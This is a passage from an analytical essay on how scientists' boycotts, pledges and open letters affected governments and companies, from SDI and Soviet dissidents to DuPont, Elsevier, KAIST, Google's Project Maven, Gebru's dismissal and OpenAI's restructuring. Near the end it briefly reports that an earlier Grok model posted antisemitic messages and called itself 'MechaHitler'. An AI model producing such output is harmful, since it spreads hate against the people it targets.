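The poll found that 54 per cent of the physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent did not. They opposed deploying it by 62 per cent to 23, and 83 per cent believed that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures. Those who said they knew most about SDI opposed it most strongly. The physicists were almost evenly split on Reagan's general performance, with 47 per cent approving and 50 per cent disapproving, so hostility to him does not explain their opposition. In a CBS News and New York Times poll in January 1985, 62 per cent of the general public had said that such a system could work.

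The same physicists favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 per cent to 21. Since 54 per cent thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, at least 31 per cent of the sample must have held that view and still favoured laboratory research on it. The pledge asked professors to turn down money for that kind of research. The poll therefore supported the signatories' opinion of the programme much more than their refusal of funding, a difference that the list of signatures could not have shown.

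William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, got a more lopsided result with a weaker method. He wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed SDI and 20 supported it. But the first sentence of his letter called SDI "doomed to failure", which gave members who disagreed little reason to reply, and nearly two thirds of the members did not answer.

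Jack Ruina shared the signatories' concern about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. His *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* argued that scientists should not press colleagues about whose money to accept. Researchers already depend on one another's judgement for grants and publication, and he feared that they would start judging one another's causes as well. Such pressure could also make the number of signatures a less reliable measure of opposition to missile defence. In a department where three quarters of the staff have signed, a young physicist who hopes for tenure may sign for unrelated reasons.

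Congress gave SDI about $1.4 billion for the 1985 fiscal year, $2.7 billion for 1986, $3.2 billion for 1987 and $3.6 billion for 1988. The budget nearly doubled in the first year after the pledge began to circulate, then grew by less than a fifth a year and levelled off at the end of the decade. Congress consistently gave Reagan less than he requested. The signatories can claim to have helped, but senators had plenty of other reasons to trim SDI. Congress was trying to cut the federal deficit, and Democratic senators' aides had already disputed the programme's claims of progress in a report based on more than 75 interviews with people involved in the work. Democrats also took control of the Senate in January 1987.

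### The suspension of exchange with the Soviet Union

Scientists who broke off contact with the Soviet Union made a narrower demand, that it free particular people. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1976 to check whether the government kept the human rights commitments it had signed the year before. Anatoly Shcharansky was active in the movement for Jewish emigration. Soviet courts gave both men long sentences.

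In 1979 more than 2,400 American scientists, calling themselves Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky (SOS), announced that they would severely restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union. The group included 13 Nobel laureates, 113 members of the National Academy of Sciences, and 18 past or present directors of major laboratories, according to JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*. The directors mattered because they could cancel visits and joint projects, while most professors could only decline an invitation.

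The Soviet government did not give way. Moscow radio and Pravda denounced the group, and on 22 January 1980 the authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident physicist, to the closed city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. SOS added his name to its own and issued a new pledge, which *PS*, an American political science journal, received for publication in its *Letters to the Editor*. According to a participant's account published by the American Physical Society, the total eventually reached 7,900 scientists in 44 countries, who also worked to move international conferences elsewhere.

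A suspension of this kind harms Soviet scientists who have done nothing wrong, and it can cut dissidents off from the foreigners who speak up for them. Sakharov answered part of that objection within weeks of the first pledge, when he and the mathematician Naum Meiman smuggled out a letter praising it on behalf of many dissidents. Other American scientists still preferred to keep talking. Several dozen members of the National Academy used their Soviet contacts to look for ways to reduce nuclear arsenals, and a boycott by all of them would have closed that channel. The record of a 1980 U.S. Congress hearing reprints letters between Valentin Turchin, an exiled Soviet physicist, and Philip Handler, the academy's president, about boycotting an international scientific forum. It also contains a telegram from delegates who chose voice over exit, in Hirschman's terms, by attending the forum and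 urging the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to bring Sakharov back.

All three men were free by the end of 1986. Shcharansky left the Soviet Union that year, Orlov followed in October, and in December Mikhail Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow. SOS then disbanded, as it had pledged to do. A target has more reason to comply when it knows what condition will end a boycott. Neither the SDI pledge nor a general call to leave AI companies includes such a condition. Like SOS, the scientists who later boycotted the South Korean university KAIST told it what would make them stop.

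But the boycott had by then lasted seven years, and the releases had much more immediate causes. *Soviet Human Rights Under Gorbachev* (Butler and Butler, 1987) recounts that the Soviet government released Shcharansky and Orlov in exchange for captured spies. Orlov's exchange also involved Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist arrested by the Soviet authorities, so Washington had a strong reason to negotiate regardless of what physicists did. Gorbachev was also trying to present himself as a more open leader. Early in 1987 he freed more than a hundred other political prisoners, most of whom had no foreign laboratory directors campaigning for them.

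The archive description of the Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records, 1975-2010* credits the releases to the US government and SOS, "among others". The National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020), which draws on KGB and Politburo files, gives the larger role to the dissidents, whose activism it says threatened the Soviet system and prepared the way for Gorbachev's reforms. Foreign scientists probably helped keep Western governments aware of the three men, whose release those governments could then seek in a trade. To show that the boycott itself worked, a historian would want a Soviet document in which officials weighed the loss of scientific contacts against keeping Sakharov in Gorky.

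### Refusal and argument

Scientists in industrial and government laboratories who opposed SDI seldom controlled where their funds came from, so for some of them a pledge to refuse SDI money would have amounted to a promise to resign. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) therefore wrote an open letter to Congress for these scientists that did not include the pledge. The letter argued that a defence able to make nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and asked legislators to limit SDI to exploratory research. This position was closer than the pledge to what the 549 physicists in the poll believed.

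In the spring of 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of directed energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams on which the more ambitious plans for SDI relied. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, reports that the panel concluded there had been too little progress to judge whether such weapons could ever work in a complete defence. The panel had seen classified research, which scientists who had cut every tie with the programme would have found difficult to do. Its findings also cast doubt on the administration's move, then under way, towards early deployment of simpler systems.

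SDI's supporters replied that the panel had interpreted its subject too broadly, and Gwynne remarks that people almost inevitably read such a report politically. Still, the supporters had to dispute the report's scope, which is harder than dismissing a statement because most engineers have not signed it. Nobody can separate the report's effect on SDI's budget from the effects of the deficit or the new Senate. Reagan left office in 1989 without deploying a system. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the Clinton administration renamed the SDI organisation and turned it towards defence against shorter-range missiles.

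West Germany offers a closer comparison, because much the same physicists issued two similar warnings less than two years apart. The Mainau declaration of 1955 had more laureates behind it but achieved nothing, while the Göttingen declaration forced Chancellor Adenauer to negotiate. The Göttingen declaration added a refusal to work on the bomb, but it also named one government, replied to a remark reported in the newspapers a week earlier, and came out in an election year. Lorenz credits the press for much of the difference and doubts that Adenauer would have given the professors any further attention without it. The refusal may have helped to convince reporters that the eighteen signatories meant what they said. Voters appear to have learned a technical fact, that nothing could shelter them from these weapons.

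## Scientists against companies, a publisher and a university

Between 1974 and 2018, scientists campaigned against a chemical manufacturer, an oil company, a publisher and a university over conduct that was legal. All four publicly conceded, at least in words, so what they did in later years is better evidence of the campaigns' effect than what they announced.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the mid-1970s DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronic parts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone,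 more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and harm human health. Molina and Rowland won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1995, but they did not have that standing in 1974 and had to persuade people on the merits of their argument.

DuPont's vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). Company officials also pledged to stop making the chemicals "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", which left DuPont to decide what counted as credible or significant. *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's (1997) history of DuPont's policy on CFCs, reports that the company was meanwhile asking legislators and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence.

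Customers reacted long before DuPont did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out non-essential aerosol uses. As with the Brent Spar, consumers could easily act on the complaint, here by buying a different spray. European producers had access to the same paper, but their governments rejected the American restrictions and the producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. The research changed what companies sold only where consumers or lawmakers acted on it.

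The pressure then eased. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences published much lower estimates of ozone loss, of 2 to 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in wider rules. DuPont had promised to give up CFCs if the evidence became strong enough, but the promise did not require it to develop substitutes, and it stopped paying for research on them.

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly in almost every case they tested. Senior managers accepted their advice, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production by 2000.

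On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still maintained in a letter to US senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and he reaffirmed the promise of 1975. Greenpeace quoted the letter in its paper *Du Pont*. Later that month a scientific review group, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone in the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

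DuPont's managers said afterwards that they had based their decision on the science. One of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are unconvinced. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy the old chemicals, so the company needed regulation to create a market for the substitutes, and it wanted the rules to bind its European competitors too. DuPont's head of external affairs also warned colleagues that a rival might announce first and take the credit. At ICI, the British producer, a manager said it had been clear for some time that CFCs were coming to an end.

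The dates help to separate these motives, though not completely. Substitutes looked as profitable on 4 March as on 24 March, when DuPont issued its new policy, so profit cannot explain why Heckert reversed himself within three weeks. The panel's findings can explain it, but they also made a stricter treaty likely, as DuPont's managers knew. Nobody can say how much of the reversal came from respect for the evidence and how much from expecting new law. Profit does explain why the company found it easy to agree. A frontier lab that promised to stop training stronger models on similar terms would not have a more expensive product ready to replace them.

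McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont heard the conclusions from an employee who had helped reach them. Rowland had been making the case from outside the company for 14 years.

The phase-out lasted because the law soon required it of everyone. In January 1990 DuPont still opposed a faster timetable, and testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions. That June governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont hurried its substitutes to market, and by 1991 its executives were urging the American regulator to speed up.

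### The Royal Society and ExxonMobil

Anyone could tell whether DuPont had stopped making a chemical. ExxonMobil promised to stop paying for certain opinions, which was harder to check.

In September 2006 Bob Ward of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to ExxonMobil about its donations to American lobby groups. Ward had read what these groups published online about climate change. DeSmog's *Royal Society Launches Direct Attack Against Exxon* quotes his results. He judged that 25 groups were consistent with the scientific literature and 39 misrepresented it by denying the evidence, exaggerating the uncertainty or giving a misleading impression of the likely effects. By his analysis, ExxonMobil had given more than $2.9 million in 2005 to organisations that misinformed the public.

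According to the Royal Society (2006), ExxonMobil had requested a meeting with the society and indicated there that it intended to stop funding the groups. Ward's letter followed up by asking when it would do so. He also objected to the company's own publications, which the society thought overstated the uncertainties. After the two sides exchanged more letters, the society wrote that ExxonMobil "has still not addressed this issue".

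The society was itself criticised for writing the letter. In *Is free speech under threat from scientists?* (2006), a transcript of a BBC Radio 4 programme, the presenter asked whether an academy's job was to "hector private companies about how they spend their money". David Whitehouse, a scientist and author, opposed the letter but said he had no quarrel with the science. The society replied that it had never objected to ExxonMobil's funding of research and did not want to stifle debate.

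ExxonMobil then publicly made its promise in its 2007 corporate citizenship report, which said that in 2008 the company would stop funding "several public policy groups" because their views on climate might distract people from the question of how the world would get its energy. The sentence, quoted in Our Compass' *Exxon still aids climate skeptics* (2010), names no groups, and "several" may mean far fewer than 39.

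ExxonMobil's own records soon cast doubt on the promise. *ExxonMobil continuing to fund climate sceptic groups, records show* (Adam, 2009, in *The Guardian*) reported that in 2008 the company gave $75,000 to the National Center for Policy Analysis and $50,000 to the Heritage Foundation, both of which Ward accused of publishing misleading information on climate change. In 2009 it gave $275,000 to four groups that co-sponsored a conference of climate sceptics in New York, and $1 million to 20 other sceptical groups. When *The Times* asked about this, ExxonMobil said it would stop funding three of the four co-sponsors, according to DeSmog's *ExxonMobil Gave $1.5M to Climate Denier Groups Last Year*.

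The funding fell by more than half in four years, from $2.9 million to about $1.3 million, if Ward's total and the 2009 total are comparable. They may not be, because different people decided which groups to count. The Guardian's *ExxonMobil gave millions to climate-denying lawmakers despite pledge*, published eight years after the promise, reported that the company had given more than $2.3 million to members of Congress and a corporate lobbying group. The wording of the promise did not cover donations to politicians, though they could serve the same purpose.

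The Royal Society cannot take full credit for any reduction in ExxonMobil's donations. On 25 September 2006 Ward received a letter of congratulation from the US House Committee on Government Reform (2006), whose writer accused another group funded by ExxonMobil of misleading Congress. American legislators were taking an interest in the donations within weeks of Ward's own letter, and Democrats won control of both houses that November. If ExxonMobil expected hearings, it had a reason to drop its most embarrassing grantees regardless of criticism from British scientists.

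Reporters could trace ExxonMobil's contributions because the company published lists of them. Without those lists, the Royal Society could have counted the 2007 promise as a success.

### The boycott of Elsevier

Scientists write the articles that academic publishers sell, review each other's work and edit the journals, often without pay. They can therefore withhold work that a publisher needs, which they could not do to an oil company. On 21 January 2012 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, called for a boycott of Elsevier, one of the largest publishers. Price (2012) reports in *Elsevier Publishing Boycott Gathers Steam Among Academics* his complaint that Elsevier's prices and policies restricted access to work that should be much easier to get. On the website The Cost of Knowledge, researchers could pledge not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to review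 for them or not to edit them.

The campaigners objected to high subscription prices, the sale of journals in large bundles, and Elsevier's attempts to restrict the free exchange of information. Elsevier had supported the Research Works Act, a US bill intended to limit open access to research, but withdrew its support by the end of February. *On the Cost of Knowledge* (Heyman, Moors and Storms, 2016) attributes the withdrawal to bad publicity but counts it among Elsevier's half-measures. Library associations had also been fighting the bill.

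Elsevier lost no subscriptions by abandoning a bill, but changing its prices or bundles would have cost it revenue, and the boycott achieved much less on those issues. The campaigners may also have weakened their case by overstating it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mysteries of the Elsevier Boycott* (2012) disputed the charge that Elsevier forced libraries to buy bundles, since Elsevier sold every journal separately. It argued that librarians felt compelled to take the bundle because it made each title so cheap.

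Nearly 16,000 researchers signed, and more than 80 per cent of them pledged not to publish with Elsevier. About four years later, Heyman and colleagues checked whether these researchers had kept that pledge. They chose chemistry and psychology, with roughly 500 signatories each, and used Google Scholar, personal websites and similar sources to list what each person had published since signing.

| What the signatories had done since signing | Share of sample |
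|---|---|
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published in at least one Elsevier journal | 23% |
| Published nothing that the researchers could find | 19% |
| Could not be identified | 21% |

Among the signatories who had published anything, 38 per cent had broken the pledge (23 divided by 60). Of all the chemists in the sample, 29 per cent had broken it by publishing with Elsevier, compared with 17 per cent of all the psychologists.

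Heyman and colleagues think the 38 per cent figure is too harsh on the signatories. The signatory was neither first nor last author in 65 per cent of cases in chemistry and 46 per cent in psychology, and authors in the middle of the list often have little say over where a paper is submitted. Some signatories may not have known that Elsevier owns *Cell* and *Neuron*. Other gaps in the data bias the count in the signatories' favour. The count leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected, and where the dates were unclear, the researchers assumed that the author had submitted the paper before signing.

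The study also doesn't compare signatories with similar scientists who did not sign. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent of those non-signatories had published with Elsevier in those years, the signatories' 38 per cent would suggest that the pledge had changed many decisions. If only 40 per cent had, it would suggest that the pledge had changed hardly any.

Heyman and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers across all fields were clearly boycotting Elsevier, a number they call a drop in the ocean. They compare the boycott to a social dilemma. A signatory who publishes in a prestigious Elsevier journal gets the full career benefit, while the boycott loses only one article, and each signatory can hope that the others will hold out. An engineer who has pledged not to work for a frontier lab is in the same position when one offers them a job, usually with much more money at stake.

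Groups did better than individuals. In 2015, all the editors of Elsevier's linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned together and founded an open-access rival, *Glossa*. That year the association of Dutch universities also asked editors to resign, and Elsevier soon agreed to gradually make articles by Dutch scientists open access, although the terms drew criticism. A publisher can lose one chemist's paper far more easily than a whole editorial board or a country's universities. Still, when University of California scientists later announced a boycott over failed subscription negotiations, Khoo, in *Boycotting Elsevier Is Not Enough*, expected the company to survive that one too.

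### KAIST and the military AI centre

In February 2018 The Korea Times (2018) reported that KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, had opened a centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems to develop AI for military weapons, with 25 KAIST researchers due to take part. The newspaper described this as joining a global competition in autonomous arms, and added its own definition of AI arms as ones that would find and kill targets without human control. The definition did not describe the centre's plans, but the boycotters' statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI and robotics researchers boycott KAIST* (2018), combined it with the phrase about global competition, as though KAIST had been reported to be building such weapons.

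Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Shin did not reply, as far as Stuart Russell knew. Russell told Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, that Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott. Fifty-six researchers from 30 countries joined it, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. They declared in the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its projects until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

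He did so within hours. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reports that he was "saddened" by the threat and denied any intention to build such weapons. The organisers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after the letter's planned release, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Walsh called it "an overnight success" in *It’s not too late to save the world from killer robots*.

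KAIST did not give up anything it had admitted to planning. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the university would continue its partnership with Hanwha and its existing defence research. The centre kept its four projects: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system, and object-tracking software. KAIST did change its publicity, removing the news of the centre's opening from its website and presenting Hanwha Systems as an IT firm.

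Shin's denial makes it almost impossible to judge whether the boycott succeeded. The boycott changed no research if the centre had never intended to build autonomous weapons. If the centre had intended to, KAIST may have dropped a project or merely renamed it, since an armed submarine that hunts by itself would also need navigation and object tracking. "Meaningful human control" had no agreed definition that an outsider could have used to check the work. The signatories did gain a public commitment from the president of a major university, which a later critic could quote against KAIST, much as campaigners used BP's green image against BP.

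The speed of KAIST's reply is easier to explain, because KAIST gave up nothing by offering the assurance, and a university that competes for international standing needs foreign colleagues to visit, collaborate and host its staff. The SDI office could spend its budget without the professors who signed the 1985 pledge, but KAIST could not make up for losing the goodwill of Hinton, Bengio and Russell by recruiting other people. The threat also covered "any part of KAIST" (letter quoted in Crowder, 2018), although most people there had nothing to do with the centre.

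Russell considered the outcome "the best we could hope for" unless KAIST cancelled the contract. He added that many signatories wanted to monitor its work to see whether Shin's declaration meant anything. But they had asked only for assurances and had no right to enter the centre or read its contracts, and there is no public sign that any of them checked.

KAIST's military work grew. In 2021 the university signed agreements with the South Korean air force and Hanwha's space business, according to the website of its security research institute. In 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to develop autonomous driving for unmanned military vehicles. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, the vehicles were to navigate rough ground on their own and estimate their position despite radio jamming. None of this breaks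 Shin's promise, because a vehicle can drive itself without choosing its own targets.

Hsu expected that many universities would now hesitate to do research that might lead to autonomous weapons. Universities still worked on other kinds of military AI. In October 2026 South Korea's defence ministry opened the first of five planned regional AI hubs with another university, Ajou. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* that the hub will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect hazardous chemicals. Walsh had no objection to that kind of work, and called clearing a minefield "a perfect job for a robot" in 2018.

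### Retaliation against Herbert Needleman

Thousands of people signed the Elsevier pledge, so no single signatory ran much risk of reprisal. Herbert Needleman, a professor of psychiatry and paediatrics at the University of Pittsburgh, ran a far greater risk because he had produced the evidence against the lead industry himself.

Needleman measured the lead in children's baby teeth, which record past exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on tests of intelligence, language and attention, even though none showed symptoms of poisoning. Lead was then a common additive in petrol. An industry research organisation asked for his data and he refused, though he shared them with other scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency examined the industry's criticisms in the 1980s and, after further analyses, accepted his main result.

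The charges returned in a lawsuit, as Needleman (1992) recounts in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*. In 1990 the US government asked him to help in its case against three lead polluters in Utah. Two psychologists appearing for the defence, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, spent two days examining his printouts. The case settled for $63 million. Ernhart and Scarr then wrote a long document accusing him of choosing cases and statistical models that exaggerated the effect of lead. The document reached the National Institutes of Health through a lawyer whose firm had earlier represented DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation in disputes over lead additives. Defence lawyers in other lead cases also received copies.

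In October 1991 Needleman learned that his university was investigating him. A first panel found no fraud but would not rule out misrepresentation. The university planned to hold the next stage in private, but Needleman asked for open hearings. The university agreed after the faculty supported him unanimously, nearly 400 scientists signed a petition and he went to court. At the hearings he produced a line of computer code, repeated 24 times in the printouts, that excluded children by fixed criteria such as head injury. Scarr agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. The hearing board unanimously cleared him in May 1992.

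That is Needleman's own account, and federal investigators were more critical. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reports that after three years they too found him not guilty of misconduct. But they also found that he had misrepresented details of his methods and published inaccurate graphs, and they told him to correct the record. His critics were right that the papers contained errors, but they had not established dishonesty, the charge that could have ended his career.

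Such an accusation can help an industry even when the scientist is cleared. Needleman told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending, and most of the ten cleared scientists Goodman interviewed felt that the public still remembered the episode after their exoneration. The attack came too late to protect leaded petrol. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by an estimated 78 per cent between 1976 and 1991, and the Heinz Awards' *Herbert Needleman* credits his work with a large part in the decisions behind that fall. But companies still faced lawsuits over old pollution, and they would benefit if jurors distrusted the best-known witness against them.

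*The disinformation playbook*, a 2021 paper on how industries influence science policy, lists accusations of misconduct, threats of legal action and abusive requests for documents as standard methods. One of its examples is Monsanto, which sent such requests to the scientists who had judged its herbicide glyphosate a probable carcinogen.

Needleman had tenure, a famous study and 400 colleagues willing to sign in his support. A critic can also lose influence without facing a formal charge. In 2007 the EPA dismissed the toxicologist Deborah Rice as chair of a panel reviewing the flame retardant deca, three years after giving her a major scientific award. Needleman, a friend of hers, describes the episode in *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008). The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, had complained that she was biased, partly because she had told Maine's legislators that the state should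 phase out the chemical. The EPA deleted her comments from the panel's report. The congressman who looked into her dismissal noted that the council had never claimed she had a financial interest in the outcome.

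## Outside criticism of AI companies since 2018 and what followed

AI companies have faced open letters, refusals to cooperate and public rebukes, much as DuPont, Elsevier and KAIST did. Most of the cases are recent, so it is often too early to say whether a concession will last. The oldest case began with a contract between Google and the Pentagon, and Google has since reversed most of its concessions.

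### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage for human analysts. Google joined it in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. In April 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel it. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed the letter and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

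Academics joined in a month later with an open letter that more than 90 had signed at its launch, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Two of its authors, Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, had testified to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, and a third, Lilly Irani, had worked at Google. The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported nearly 300 names by 15 May, and ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* lists 1,179 by 25 June. Bengio signed, as did Terry Winograd, who had been the graduate adviser at Stanford of Larry Page, a Google co-founder and one of the people the letter addressed.

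The academics wanted Google to end the contract, support a ban on autonomous weapons, and promise never to develop military technology or let armed forces use the personal data it held.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Kelleher (2018) describes them as the product of months of debate inside the company. The academics got perhaps half of what they had asked for. Google let the contract run until March 2019, kept the right to do other work for the military and did not endorse a treaty.

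It is hard to credit the academics with much of this, because Google had begun drafting the principles before the academics wrote. Fortune (2018) reported in mid-April that Greene had told a staff meeting about the draft and had promised to sign no similar contract until it was finished. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) says Google decided not to renew the Maven contract because it hoped to head off a rebellion by its employees. Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

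Antonio Casilli, one of the first academics to sign, nonetheless wrote in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (casilli.fr, 2018) that Google had released its principles "following our joint action". The joint action included the staff, so the sentence is not false, but anyone who collected successes from signatories' websites would count this as a success for scientists. The letter may have encouraged employees who were wondering whether to sign or resign, but thousands of employees had already objected without it.

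The principles did have some effect on later business. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Fortune (2018) reports that Google was unsure the work would fit its principles and also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one bidder. Google also admitted that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so it may have had little chance of winning the contract anyway.

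Google removed the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making it and weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a blog post that did not mention the old promise. They wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

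In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged Pichai to refuse. The Next Web reports that the contract advises against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight but does not prohibit them, and that the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions under the deal, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Fortune (2026) contrasts this outcome with 2018, when management gave way to employees. About a seventh as many employees signed this time, though the workforce was roughly twice as large.

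In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which suggests that some of its reluctance from 2018 outlived the pledge. But by then Google had no published rule against weapons that outsiders could quote.

### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

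Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter calling on Google to explain how it had rejected the paper and to commit to academic freedom. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review. In February 2021 Google announced that, as a result of the review, it would tie some executives' pay to diversity goals and change how it handled sensitive departures and approved research, but it did not publish the review's findings. On the same day it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company.

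Some academics then stopped cooperating with Google. In March the organisers of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing that was about to present Gebru's paper, suspended the company's sponsorship. Luke Stark, a professor at Western University in Ontario, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google. Two roboticists withdrew from a Google workshop. In May Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, said they would no longer take the company's money.

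Gebru got neither an explanation she accepted nor her job back. The refusals may have damaged Google's standing among researchers, but they cost it no money. Google kept Stark's award, which was worth about ten seconds of its revenue. A company that gives grants to win goodwill loses something when a recipient refuses in public, and it loses more if others follow. Few did, and most academics who held Google money in 2021 continued to accept it.

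Gebru's dismissal may have hurt Google more through its effect on the company's own staff. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and is Yoshua Bengio's brother, resigned in April 2021, though he did not publicly give her dismissal as his reason. In May Google announced plans to double its AI ethics staff to 200 people. It may have been trying to repair the damage, or it may have needed more ethics staff as it added its language models to its products.

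The letter's main demand would have cost Google very little money, but it would have required senior managers to account publicly for a decision about one of their employees when a lawsuit was possible.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit would hold shares in it but give up control.

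In April 2025 more than 30 people published an open letter against OpenAI's planned conversion. They included Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several former OpenAI employees. They wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware instead of OpenAI's managers, because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and both states supervise charities. Either attorney general could have sued to block the conversion.

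Within two weeks, on 5 May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, its chairman, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. His mention of the attorneys general is some evidence that they influenced the decision.

The letter may still have helped, since it gave the attorneys general legal arguments and assured them of respectable support. But they had already been looking into OpenAI for months. A coalition of Californian non-profits had petitioned Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, in January. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now ran a competitor, was suing to stop the conversion, and in March a federal judge had offered him an early trial. Any of these pressures might have led to the same change in conduct without Hinton's signature.

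The concession has lasted, but it was smaller than the headlines suggested. Under the structure OpenAI completed in October 2025, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and initially owned about 26 per cent of the company. Delaware's attorney general attached conditions on safety and on the non-profit's authority, though the non-profit may never use its powers against investors. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' profits, which mattered most to them and which several of the letter's signatories had wanted to keep.

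A follow-up letter in August 2025 got much less attention. In it, more than a hundred people, including Hinton, asked OpenAI seven questions about the restructuring, such as whether it would keep its legal duty to put its mission before profit. Answering them would have been far easier than restructuring the company again. OpenAI never published a point-by-point reply, though some answers appeared in the legal documents in October.

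### xAI's missing safety report

Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document that other leading labs usually publish with a major model to describe its safety tests and their results.

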